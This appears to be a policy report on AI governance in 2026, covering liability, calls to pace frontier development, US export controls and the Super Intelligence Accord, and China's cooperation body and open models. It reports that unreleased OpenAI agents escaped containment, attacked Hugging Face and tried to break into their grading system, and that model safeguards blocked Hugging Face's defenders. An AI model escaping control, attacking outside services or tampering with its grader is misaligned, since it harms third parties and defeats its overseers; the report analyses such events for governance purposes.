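Liability, or a company's legal duty to pay for harm it causes, depends less on public attention. A victim can sue years after the newspapers have lost interest, and insurers have their own reasons to demand precautions. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from such claims, and that liability alone is not enough. A court can make a company pay for a stolen database, but no company could pay for a pandemic, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest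 against the worst risks. Politicians can also change their minds about liability, as when the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025.

People may also support rules because of harms they see every day, such as job losses, fraud and chatbots that endanger children. American states kept passing AI laws, including a Utah law on mental health chatbots, while the G7 was losing interest in safety. These concerns don't need a catastrophe to last, because new victims keep appearing.

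A rule that protects children from a chatbot does little to stop an AI agent from breaking into a power grid. But the two problems share some solutions, such as reporting incidents and giving regulators access to companies' records, so a law written for one can help with the other. Leicht thinks that if safety advocates join campaigns against job losses or data centres, their opponents can blame them for every unpopular result, which makes it harder to win support for other measures later.

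Florian Rabitz, a political scientist, argues that uncertainty makes it very hard for states to agree on strong rules for a new technology. This gets easier with time, but if states wait until everyone agrees on the danger, people will already have built their economies and habits around the technology.

### The Hugging Face attack and the calls to slow down

Leicht thought it unwise to rely on a disaster to wake governments up, because AI "could go well up until it goes really badly". The first serious accident might be a catastrophe. The political response to a much smaller accident in the summer of 2026 shows what can follow a warning that hurts nobody.

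In July, several unreleased OpenAI models worked together to escape their closed environment. They took over one of OpenAI's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, according to IFP. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that nobody had asked the agents for these attacks and that they also tried to break into the system that graded their work. The economic damage was minimal. Amodei fears that within six to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is a personal forecast, and Amodei runs Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, but he acknowledges that his own company has had similar, less severe incidents.

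On 28 July, employees of frontier AI companies published a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures on the first day, and Willison (2026) put the number at 1,324 in early August. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described the tools as preparation in case slowing down became necessary.

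OpenAI endorsed the effort as a company. In its statement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI said that AI development may one day accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it. That wording allowed OpenAI to support the idea without changing its plans.

IFP found that the petition's signatories had given no specific justification for their main claims. It found good evidence that companies were automating more of their AI research, but less evidence about how dangerous this would be or whether pacing was the right response. It still favoured preparing early, partly because a frightened public might otherwise push politicians into crude measures, such as a recently proposed ban on AI data centres. That ban would slow AI research but also leave less computing power for useful work.

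In September, the lead authors of three state AI safety laws went further than the employees. In a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on all frontier developers to agree on a framework for pacing immediately. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* about a week later. He argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of capable agents. Now an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. Pacing would not mean halting development, but companies would take enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm it. The essay proposes three steps:

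1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access as its employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

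Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The other steps need cooperation from competitors or governments. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported that leaders of some other large AI companies joined the call for a slowdown, while President Trump played it down.

The Hugging Face attack was only one cause of this. Amodei's other reason for writing was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The employees were also worried about automated research and competitive pressure. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) linked the new mood to a summer of rapid gains in capability. The petition and the essay might still have appeared without the attack, though perhaps with less public attention.

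Researchers had also been worried for years. Fortune (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. The figure rose to 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of AI. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a similar estimate in September 2026. The events of that summer may have increased experts' willingness to act together more than they changed experts' beliefs.

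### What had changed by December

The first of Amodei's steps made the most progress. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its assessments. Companies that signed September's voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. In early December, Reuters reported that six companies had agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month.

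Anthropic had concluded that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research. In one of its first reports under this arrangement, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Outsiders would have found it hard to raise that doubt without seeing the company's private data.

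Readers still have to take much of METR's work on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the reports, and in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern in a race, but it means competition limits what the public can learn about safety. METR could at least say when removals affected its conclusions.

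The second and third steps had gone less far. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, four months after the attack, Amodei (2026) welcomed the new channel for AI incidents between the United States and China. But Amodei, the most prominent supporter of pacing, still offered only an early outline of possible laws on frontier AI. They would require risk assessments, tests and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI could improve itself.

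So a warning without a catastrophe did help persuade companies and governments to do more, mostly to share more information. Governments had not yet given up much, and a few months is too short to show whether their interest will last. The warning came from a safety failure. If safety methods kept pace with capabilities, such incidents would be rarer, and politicians would have to act on test results and forecasts instead.

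Governments could prepare for this by deciding in advance what would trigger action. IFP proposes setting thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power towards safety work or useful applications. Officials would then not have to win the whole argument again during a crisis. But thresholds only help if people keep their promises once one is crossed.

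### Anthropic's withdrawn commitment to pause

In February 2026, five months before the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic dropped its commitments to unilaterally pause development. The company had built its reputation on caution, so the decision is important evidence about whether voluntary restraint can survive competition.

A serious argument against pausing alone is that it may hand the lead to a less careful rival. Axios found a growing view in the industry that no single developer could risk slowing down alone. In November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the technology has great benefits. He also wrote that Anthropic had many times given up revenue and parts of its lead to serve its mission.

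Critics think Anthropic is helping to create the danger it warns about. On 18 November, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and cited the February decision. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Mowshowitz objects that by racing to the front to set a good example, Anthropic also pushes its competitors to race.

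The critics are right that a promise to pause matters most when keeping it puts the company at a disadvantage. If a company can withdraw the promise as competition grows, regulators and rivals cannot rely on it. But Anthropic's defenders can say that the promise was always unlikely to last without similar promises from others, and that withdrawing it openly was more honest than breaking it later. On either view, one company's commitment is a poor substitute for a rule that also binds its competitors.

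Some voluntary restraint remained. Fortune reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training while they investigated. A company gives up much less by pausing briefly after an alarming incident than by pausing with no end date, especially when a major rival is pausing too. Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators is also easier to keep, since it requires the company to reveal information but not to stop work. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but this leaves the judgement to a company that would lose a great deal by stopping.

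## The United States: domestic measures and rejection of global rules

The strongest AI models come from companies under American law, so the US government can do more than any other to turn companies' promises into rules. Throughout 2025 and 2026, President Trump's administration opposed international regulation of AI. It also promised light regulation at home but sometimes held back individual models, often in private.

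### The case against global rules

Vice President JD Vance (2025), in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, told other governments that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He argued that restricting AI now would paralyse a very promising technology and unfairly help the companies already ahead. A large company can afford lawyers who understand European privacy law, while a small one may block European users instead. The Washington Times (2025) quotes him as saying that building power plants and chip factories would win the AI future and "hand-wringing about safety" would not. He still asked for international rules that would help the technology grow.

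The AI Action Plan of July 2025 turned this outlook into instructions for federal agencies. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an archive copy with notes, classes it as a document that applies mainly to the government rather than private companies. The plan includes safety work, such as research on how models reach their outputs and tests of whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It also directs American diplomats to resist burdensome regulation and Chinese influence in the international bodies that discuss AI. The administration therefore accepted that AI could be dangerous but wanted Americans to deal with the danger themselves.

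Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office and led the American delegation to New Delhi, gave the fullest version of the reasoning in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said, arguing that governance must be local because people in different countries have different needs. He thinks centralised control in the name of safety makes tyranny more likely, and that fear of AI could lead countries to neglect it as they neglected nuclear power. He told developing countries that rules about speculative risks would shut them out of the AI economy, and offered them American technology and help paying for it. The United States would profit from those sales, so it has a commercial reason to oppose rules that slow them.

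Trump took the same position at the United Nations on 22 September 2026. *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (Kovac, 2026) reports that he said the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He also said that "we have to be careful" with the technology. *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) reports that he said of the competition, "whoever wins super intelligence wins", and claimed that America was far ahead of China.

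These speeches rest on the belief that leading in AI protects a country. The country with the best models can find weaknesses in its own networks first, discourage attacks and sell the systems on which other countries come to depend. If an authoritarian government led instead, it could use those advantages to watch and censor people far beyond its borders. Vance said in Paris that hostile governments had already used AI in these ways, and he promised to stop them (Grabien, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*).

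A related argument is that global rules would bind the United States more than its rivals. A cap on capability would stop the leader first and leave the others room to catch up. American journalists, courts and employees would also probably expose a company that broke the rules, whereas the Chinese government could hide a violation more easily. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme shows that this fear is reasonable.

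This objection is a good one against promises that nobody can check, but it is weaker against an agreement with inspections, which Kratsios did not discuss in New Delhi. The administration has also opened a dialogue on AI with China despite rejecting global governance.

The argument from leadership has a different weakness, because being ahead protects Americans from other countries' models but not from American ones. In July 2026, agents from OpenAI, an American company, attacked Hugging Face.

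### Early access and the withdrawal of Anthropic's models

In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order on AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) lists its aims as stronger cybersecurity, protection for critical infrastructure and continued American leadership. The order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the best models up to 30 days before their release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. On paper, a company could refuse access and release its model anyway.

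On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice.

Export law is a powerful tool for this because officials can require a licence before a company supplies a product to foreigners. They can also impose the requirement on a single company by letter, without publishing a general rule, as they did with Nvidia's chips in 2022. Frontier developers have customers worldwide and many foreign employees, so losing permission to serve foreigners would disrupt most of their business.

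Under an ordinary licensing system, companies know what they have to prove, how long a decision will take and how to appeal. Here, much of that is unclear to outsiders. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that officials would not explain how the framework worked. They have some reason for secrecy, since a detailed test of a model's hacking skills could show attackers what to try. But the government could keep the test secret and still publish the level of danger at which it would delay a model.

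Secrecy also makes it hard to rule out favouritism. The Pentagon had earlier labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). These facts do not show that politics decided what happened in June, and OpenAI faced restrictions too. But if officials applied a published standard, Anthropic and its competitors could see whether they were being treated alike.

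### The Accord on Super Intelligence

A week after his UN speech, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The name is misleading to anyone who knows the usual meaning of superintelligence, because Trump had just told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" for all AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

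1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they are aligned, both in training and in use. It also tries to keep them from breaking into other people's systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and oversees the repairs.

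The Accord creates no legal duties, but it leaves open the possibility of later laws. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. The people involved disagreed about whether more was needed. Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

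The four layers resemble the way large companies check their accounts. Financial auditors also depend on fees from the companies they examine, and after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, Congress created a public board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of listed companies. AI auditors will need similar supervision if they are to report bad news even when it could lose them a client. Trump said he was considering a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, but did not name any members.

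In October, a White House task force began to follow up on these promises. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force had adopted a charter, and Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that it had also told companies to report incidents.

On 3 December, the task force and the companies agreed on dates. The companies have until 31 December to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start work before the standards they are meant to apply are settled. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) adds that board reviews also have a January date. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that describes the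 Accord as nonbinding, so a company that misses a date would not be fined, though it would risk embarrassment and the president's anger.

The government's measures differ greatly in legal force:

| Measure | What is binding | Who checks | What is secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Agencies must follow it, but companies may decline to give access | Government testers | How the framework operates, and most test results |
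| Withdrawal of Anthropic's models | Export law, with penalties for breaking it | The Commerce Department | How officials decide which models to stop |
| September Accord | Nothing in law | Company staff, outside auditors and board committees | Reports to the board, unless the company publishes them |
| December deadlines | Nothing in law | The White House task force | What the auditors find, unless the company publishes it |
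| Chip export controls | Export law, with fines and prison sentences | The Commerce Department | Individual licence applications |

### Chip export controls

The chip controls are older than the Trump administration's other measures and have changed more often. They require a licence to sell advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China and some other countries. The main test multiplies the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. A chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 4,992. The newer H100 scores about 15,800.

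President Biden's administration introduced the controls in October 2022. At first, they covered a chip only if it also had fast connections to other chips. So Nvidia sold China the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections, and DeepSeek used it to train its V3 model. Officials closed that gap in 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores only about 2,400 but has fast memory, so it is more useful for running finished models than for training new ones.

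In January 2025, just before leaving office, the Biden administration extended the controls to most of the world. Its "diffusion framework" sorted countries into tiers, limited how many chips the middle tier could buy, and required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration dropped the framework in May. Kratsios said in New Delhi that it had put partners such as India in a second tier. A year after dropping the framework, the Trump administration used export law to stop two of Anthropic's models.

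Trump's policy on chip sales to China changed several times in 2025. In April, his administration required a licence for the H20, which has half the threshold score. It relented in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to hand over 15% of its revenue from those sales. In December, Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200 in return for 25% of the revenue. The H200 scores about the same as the H100 and more than three times the threshold. In January 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule for considering such sales case by case.

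Supporters of strict controls argue that the controls allow more time for safety work, because Chinese developers with fewer chips will train weaker models or take longer. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that the controls mainly help Chinese chipmakers, because customers who cannot buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei. Huang has a commercial interest in opposing the controls, since Nvidia loses sales under them, but Huawei does benefit from less competition.

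The delay helps only if someone uses the extra time for safety work. Trump has said that he will not slow the industry, so under his policy the lead mostly lets American companies build more capable models. The controls would do more for safety if they came with an agreement to pace development, or if the US government gave its testers more time whenever a model worried them.

The controls give Chinese officials a reason to distrust Washington, but Washington could also offer to relax them if China accepted inspections of its largest data centres, and those inspections would make both countries safer. Trump used up some of that bargaining power by selling access for a share of the revenue without getting any safety commitment. Repeated changes to the controls also make a future offer less credible, because a Chinese company could not be sure that next year's rules would let it keep buying.

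Chinese companies can also get around the controls by using chips in other countries, as the White House says the developer of Kimi K3 did in Thailand. Gaps like this shorten the delay the controls can cause, although renting chips abroad is still less secure and less convenient for a Chinese developer than owning them.

### Trump's reply to the calls for a slowdown

In September 2026, when Amodei called for AI companies to pace development, Trump dismissed the danger to humanity as a "hoax". He wrote on social media that the only safeguard AI needed was a "high IQ" president, as Roytburg reports. In the same post, he named Amodei and pointed to his administration's great criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. At the United Nations, he compared people who fear AI to those who warned about global warming, and said he would not "stifle growth" of something bigger than the industrial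 revolution.

The comparison is a poor argument. Kovac notes that Trump's claims about climate change were false. Even if they had been true, a wrong forecast about the weather would not show whether people can control an AI agent. Some warnings about AI also come from the people who build it, even though they have a financial interest in sounding reassuring.

Trump's actions were more cautious than his words. Within three weeks of Amodei's essay, he signed an accord that asked companies to watch for misaligned models and let outsiders check their work. He seems willing to accept precautions that companies choose or his own officials impose, as long as nobody asks the whole industry to slow down.

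His administration was divided. Sacks treated the Accord as a success for self-regulation, while the NSA, as VandeHei reports, was occasionally delaying the release of new models. Officials who protect military networks see what a model can do to those networks before the public does. Other officials want to sell American AI abroad, which is harder if Washington keeps delaying the best products.

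Industry leaders were also divided, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly supporting Amodei's call and Huang calling the fears overblown. A slowdown would probably reduce demand for Nvidia's chips. It might also help the leading developers, as Vance warned in Paris, because limits on every company make it harder for newcomers to catch up. The companies' interests are a reason to examine their proposals closely, but they are not evidence of whether the danger is real.

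The divisions in Congress do not follow party lines. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, although the White House wanted to limit such laws. Two months later, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring developers of advanced AI to submit their systems for government testing. In January 2026, with strong support from both parties, a House committee approved a bill that would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China. However, House Speaker Mike Johnson stood beside Trump and the executives on the day they signed the Accord. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, told senators that September that Congress had about a year to act.

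### What a later president could change

A new president could revoke the June order on the first day in office, as Trump did with Biden's main AI order. Biden's order had used a 1950 defence production law to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. A president who wanted to go further than Trump could try to make early access compulsory by executive order, but companies could challenge this broader use of the 1950 law in court. A new law from Congress would be legally much safer.

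Export controls are easier to extend. Congress gave the president wide authority over them in 2018 and left courts little power to review how the Commerce Department uses it. A later president could require a licence before foreigners used any model above a certain level of ability, and grant licences only to companies that had passed safety tests. That would turn the pressure on Anthropic in June 2026 into a regular system with published rules. A president who wanted to sell as much American AI as possible could relax the controls just as quickly.

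The Accord would be the easiest measure to abandon, because the companies can stop complying without breaking any law. But the government is also a large customer. In May 2026, eight AI companies agreed to put their systems on the military's classified networks, according to the White House. A later president could make outside audits a condition of such contracts. This would not affect a company that could do without government business, and it might give the military more influence over which safeguards a model keeps.

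California and New York have passed laws that require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and no president can repeal them. Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress could override them. But without a federal law to replace them, they remain the most durable legal duties that American frontier developers have.

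Foreign governments have to consider how long an American promise will last. Trump has twice taken the United States out of the Paris climate agreement, which presidents joined without a vote in the Senate. A formal treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, which would be hard to get for limits on an industry that both parties want to lead the world. A president could still leave such a treaty, as Trump did in 2019 with a missile treaty the Senate had approved.

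## China: state direction, open models and its own cooperation body

China supports the global governance of AI that the Trump administration rejects. It has proposed worldwide rules since 2023, founded an international organisation for AI in 2026, and often says that people must stay in control of the technology. But Chinese companies publish powerful models that nobody can withdraw once they are released, and the government promotes AI as a source of economic growth and military strength.

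### Official texts and their authority

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and China (2025) was still presenting it to a United Nations commission two years later. In it, the government wrote that AI governance affects the fate of all humanity and that countries should give equal weight to development and security. It asked developers to always keep AI under human control. In an obvious complaint about American policy, it also opposed technological monopolies and exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI.

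A more practical plan followed in July 2025. The *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025) describes AI as a possible "international public good" and supports open-source communities and the sharing of information about threats.

At the White House in September 2026, Xi said that AI must stay "always under human control". Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, notes that speakers at the UN Security Council had used very similar words the day before, and that the similarity helped Beijing look like the responsible party. China's own 2023 initiative already contained an almost identical phrase, so Xi did not need to borrow it from the UN speakers.

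Two texts from November 2026 go further. On 3 November, China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the news site Ifeng. The essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, in the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

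Foreign readers can easily give such texts too much weight or too little, because their authority varies:

| Kind of text | Example | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Law or regulation | The 2023 rules on generative AI | Companies must obey, and regulators can punish them |
| Statement by Xi | AI "always under human control" | Officials have to follow the direction but work out the details themselves |
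| Agency announcement | The November promise of laws and standards | The agency has work to do, but the content and date can change |
| Diplomatic proposal | The 2023 initiative and the 2025 plan | It gives the government's position and creates no legal duties |
| Essay in a Party journal | The Qiushi warning | The Party tolerates or approves of the view, but nobody has to act on it |
| State media commentary | Global Times editorials | It may be harsher than anything diplomats would say |

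China's binding AI rules mostly govern content. A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must assess its security and register it with regulators, who require its output to uphold "core socialist values". Other rules require companies to label AI-generated material. The government therefore has the power to stop a product before release and staff who know how to do it, which many countries lack. But content checks, such as whether a chatbot criticises the Party, don't show whether an agent would resist being shut down.

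The standards promised in November could fill this gap if they include tests for dangerous abilities, but they may take a while. The State Council, China's cabinet, put a draft AI law on its work plan in 2023, and more than three years later officials were still promising to speed up legislation.

### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in July 2025, as China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reported. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. According to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the organisation is an independent intergovernmental body that aims to promote cooperation and global governance, and to keep AI developing in a "beneficial,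 safe and fair direction".

The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan are among the Asian members. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November, the foreign ministry counted 38 founding members.

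No major Western democracy has joined China's cooperation body. The United States is not a member, so the members' agreements will not bind the companies that build the strongest models. China is the only member with several developers near the frontier. The other members can ask China for models and training, but few of them have the experts to check what Chinese companies are doing.

The organisation's powers appear modest. CCTV News (2026), part of China's state broadcaster, describes it as a platform for exchange that will not impose "unnecessary" restrictions on its members' AI development or stop them from working with others. Its three priorities are helping developing countries build their AI capabilities, matching countries that need technology with those that can supply it, and supporting the United Nations. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established*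 (2026), from a communications body of post-Soviet states, adds that the organisation will harmonise technical standards and make different countries' systems work together. Common standards would be the third of the four degrees of cooperation if members enforced them at home. Official descriptions do not mention inspections, penalties or limits on what anyone may build.

The organisation has barely begun its work. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, making China the first member to do so. Three days later, Xinhua reported that Beijing was still working to get the organisation running.

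Xi has offered more immediate benefits. Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) reports that China will provide developing countries with 5,000 training places over five years and install its AI weather-warning system in 30 countries. If the places went only to the other 37 members, each would get about 27 a year. That could make a real difference to a small ministry with no AI specialists, but not to a country that wants to build its own frontier model.

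The organisation is outside the UN system, which is awkward for a government that says the UN should be at the centre of AI governance. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, also recommend a UN-centred system and worry that existing efforts are too fragmented. Beijing can reply that the organisation supports the UN and that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing. The organisation can also act faster than the UN because the United States isn't there to object. But a body that China proposed, hosts and helps to pay for will probably give more weight to China's interests than a UN agency would.

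### Why Beijing links safety to access

When Chinese officials discuss the dangers of AI, they usually also discuss who gets to use it. In October 2026, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that every country has a right to the basic capabilities for "independent AI development", and that global governance cannot become fairer until developing countries grow stronger together. Xinhua's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026) also quotes him calling for respect for every country's "digital sovereignty", meaning its control over its own technology and data.

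There is a good argument for this link. A government without engineers or computers cannot test a foreign model, so it has to trust the company that built the model. It also has little reason to enforce expensive rules on a technology that gives it nothing. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty relied on a similar bargain, in which countries gave up nuclear weapons and kept a right to peaceful nuclear technology, but they also had to let inspectors check how they used it. Beijing is offering access to AI without asking for such checks.

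The link also serves China's interests. At the Security Council in September, Pakistan, a founding member of the new organisation, warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this partly as a criticism of American chip controls, which Xi was asking Trump to loosen that same week. If developing countries see the controls as an attack on their progress, China will have more allies in opposing them. China's objection to export controls is inconsistent, because in 2025 it restricted exports of rare earth metals that other countries' manufacturers need.

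### Open-weight models as policy

Open-weight models are the most useful thing China can offer these countries. A ministry in Tanzania can download one, adapt it to Swahili and run it on local computers, so no foreign company can read its data or cut off its access. American companies mostly sell access to closed models that stay on their own servers. *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, describes China as seeking worldwide adoption of cheap, open models and American companies as using their better chips to build more advanced models. Chinese models have gained users in the United States too, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said America needs more open models to compete.

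The companies have their own reasons to publish their models. Chip controls limit how many customers they can serve from their own data centres, but others can run a published model on their own chips. Publishing can also help a little-known company win foreign users who would not trust it with their data. The government has adopted the companies' strategy, and the new organisation plans to build an open-source ecosystem.

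Open models can also improve safety. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's staff tried to use closed American models to defend the company, but the models' safeguards blocked them. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the Security Council that they used an open model from China instead. Delangue has a commercial interest in defending open models because Hugging Face's business depends on them, but the problem he described was real, since safeguards that cannot tell defenders from attackers will sometimes block defenders.

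Once a developer has published a model, though, limits on its use are very hard to enforce. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to a headline alongside MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Compressed to four bits per parameter, a common technique, the model takes up 1.4 terabytes. That is slightly too much for the memory of 16 H100 chips, the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would leave unmonitored. But 16 of the newer H200s have about the same computing power and enough memory to hold K3. A treaty that counted only computing power would therefore let people run the model without monitoring.

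Publishing weights also conflicts with China's plan for life-cycle safety standards, because a developer cannot monitor, fix or retire a copy on somebody else's computer. Strict standards would therefore have to apply mainly before release, and regulators would sometimes have to forbid a company from publishing its best model. China would then lose some of the foreign goodwill that open models bring.

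### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argues that the story of China racing to build superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues quote him to support their own doubts about such a race. In 2024, an official US commission recommended that the government set up a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Much of the lobbying comes from American technology companies. Some of those involved may believe the story, while others may be deliberately exaggerating the threat, as groups with inside knowledge and something to gain have done before.

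Ó hÉigeartaigh co-led the World Internet Conference's safety programme, which has Chinese government support, but anyone can check his claim that the story began in America against American speeches and lobbying. The harder problem is that the story could be true even if it did begin there.

Chinese companies and the Chinese state both have high ambitions for AI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a beginning and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his company is aiming for AGI. In 2017, the state set a target of making China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, and in 2025 it started an AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion).

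China's AI spending is large but does not look like an all-out effort to overtake the United States. Alibaba announced 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) for AI and cloud computing over three years, while Amazon planned to spend about $100 billion in 2025 alone. The Chinese government's main AI plan of 2025 set targets for how widely people and businesses use AI, but no date for building AGI. Regulators also discouraged Chinese companies from buying some of the Nvidia chips that Washington still allowed. A government determined to reach superintelligence first would have wanted every good chip it could get. The decision makes more sense as part of a longer effort to stop depending on American suppliers, which could still leave China better placed to race later.

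China's army is a stronger reason for concern. Its planners have written for years about "intelligentised" warfare, and in 2025 the state arms maker Norinco showed a military vehicle that ran on DeepSeek's software. Such uses worsen the security dilemma because American officers have to prepare for them. But putting an existing model into a vehicle is very different from trying to build a system more capable than people at nearly everything.

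The publication of frontier research also suggests that China is not racing to build superintelligence. If its leaders believed that the first country to build it would dominate the rest, they would have good reason to keep their best models secret. But Chinese companies may share their work only because they are behind. Alibaba kept the weights of its Qwen3-Max model private in 2025, and a wider move towards closed models would be a warning sign. China might also have a secret project, although Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to find very large chip clusters fairly easily.

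American officials also accuse China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models, and China accuses the United States of wanting a monopoly. One way to extract capabilities is distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. Distillation helps a follower catch up cheaply but helps much less in taking the lead, because a developer at the front has no better model to copy.

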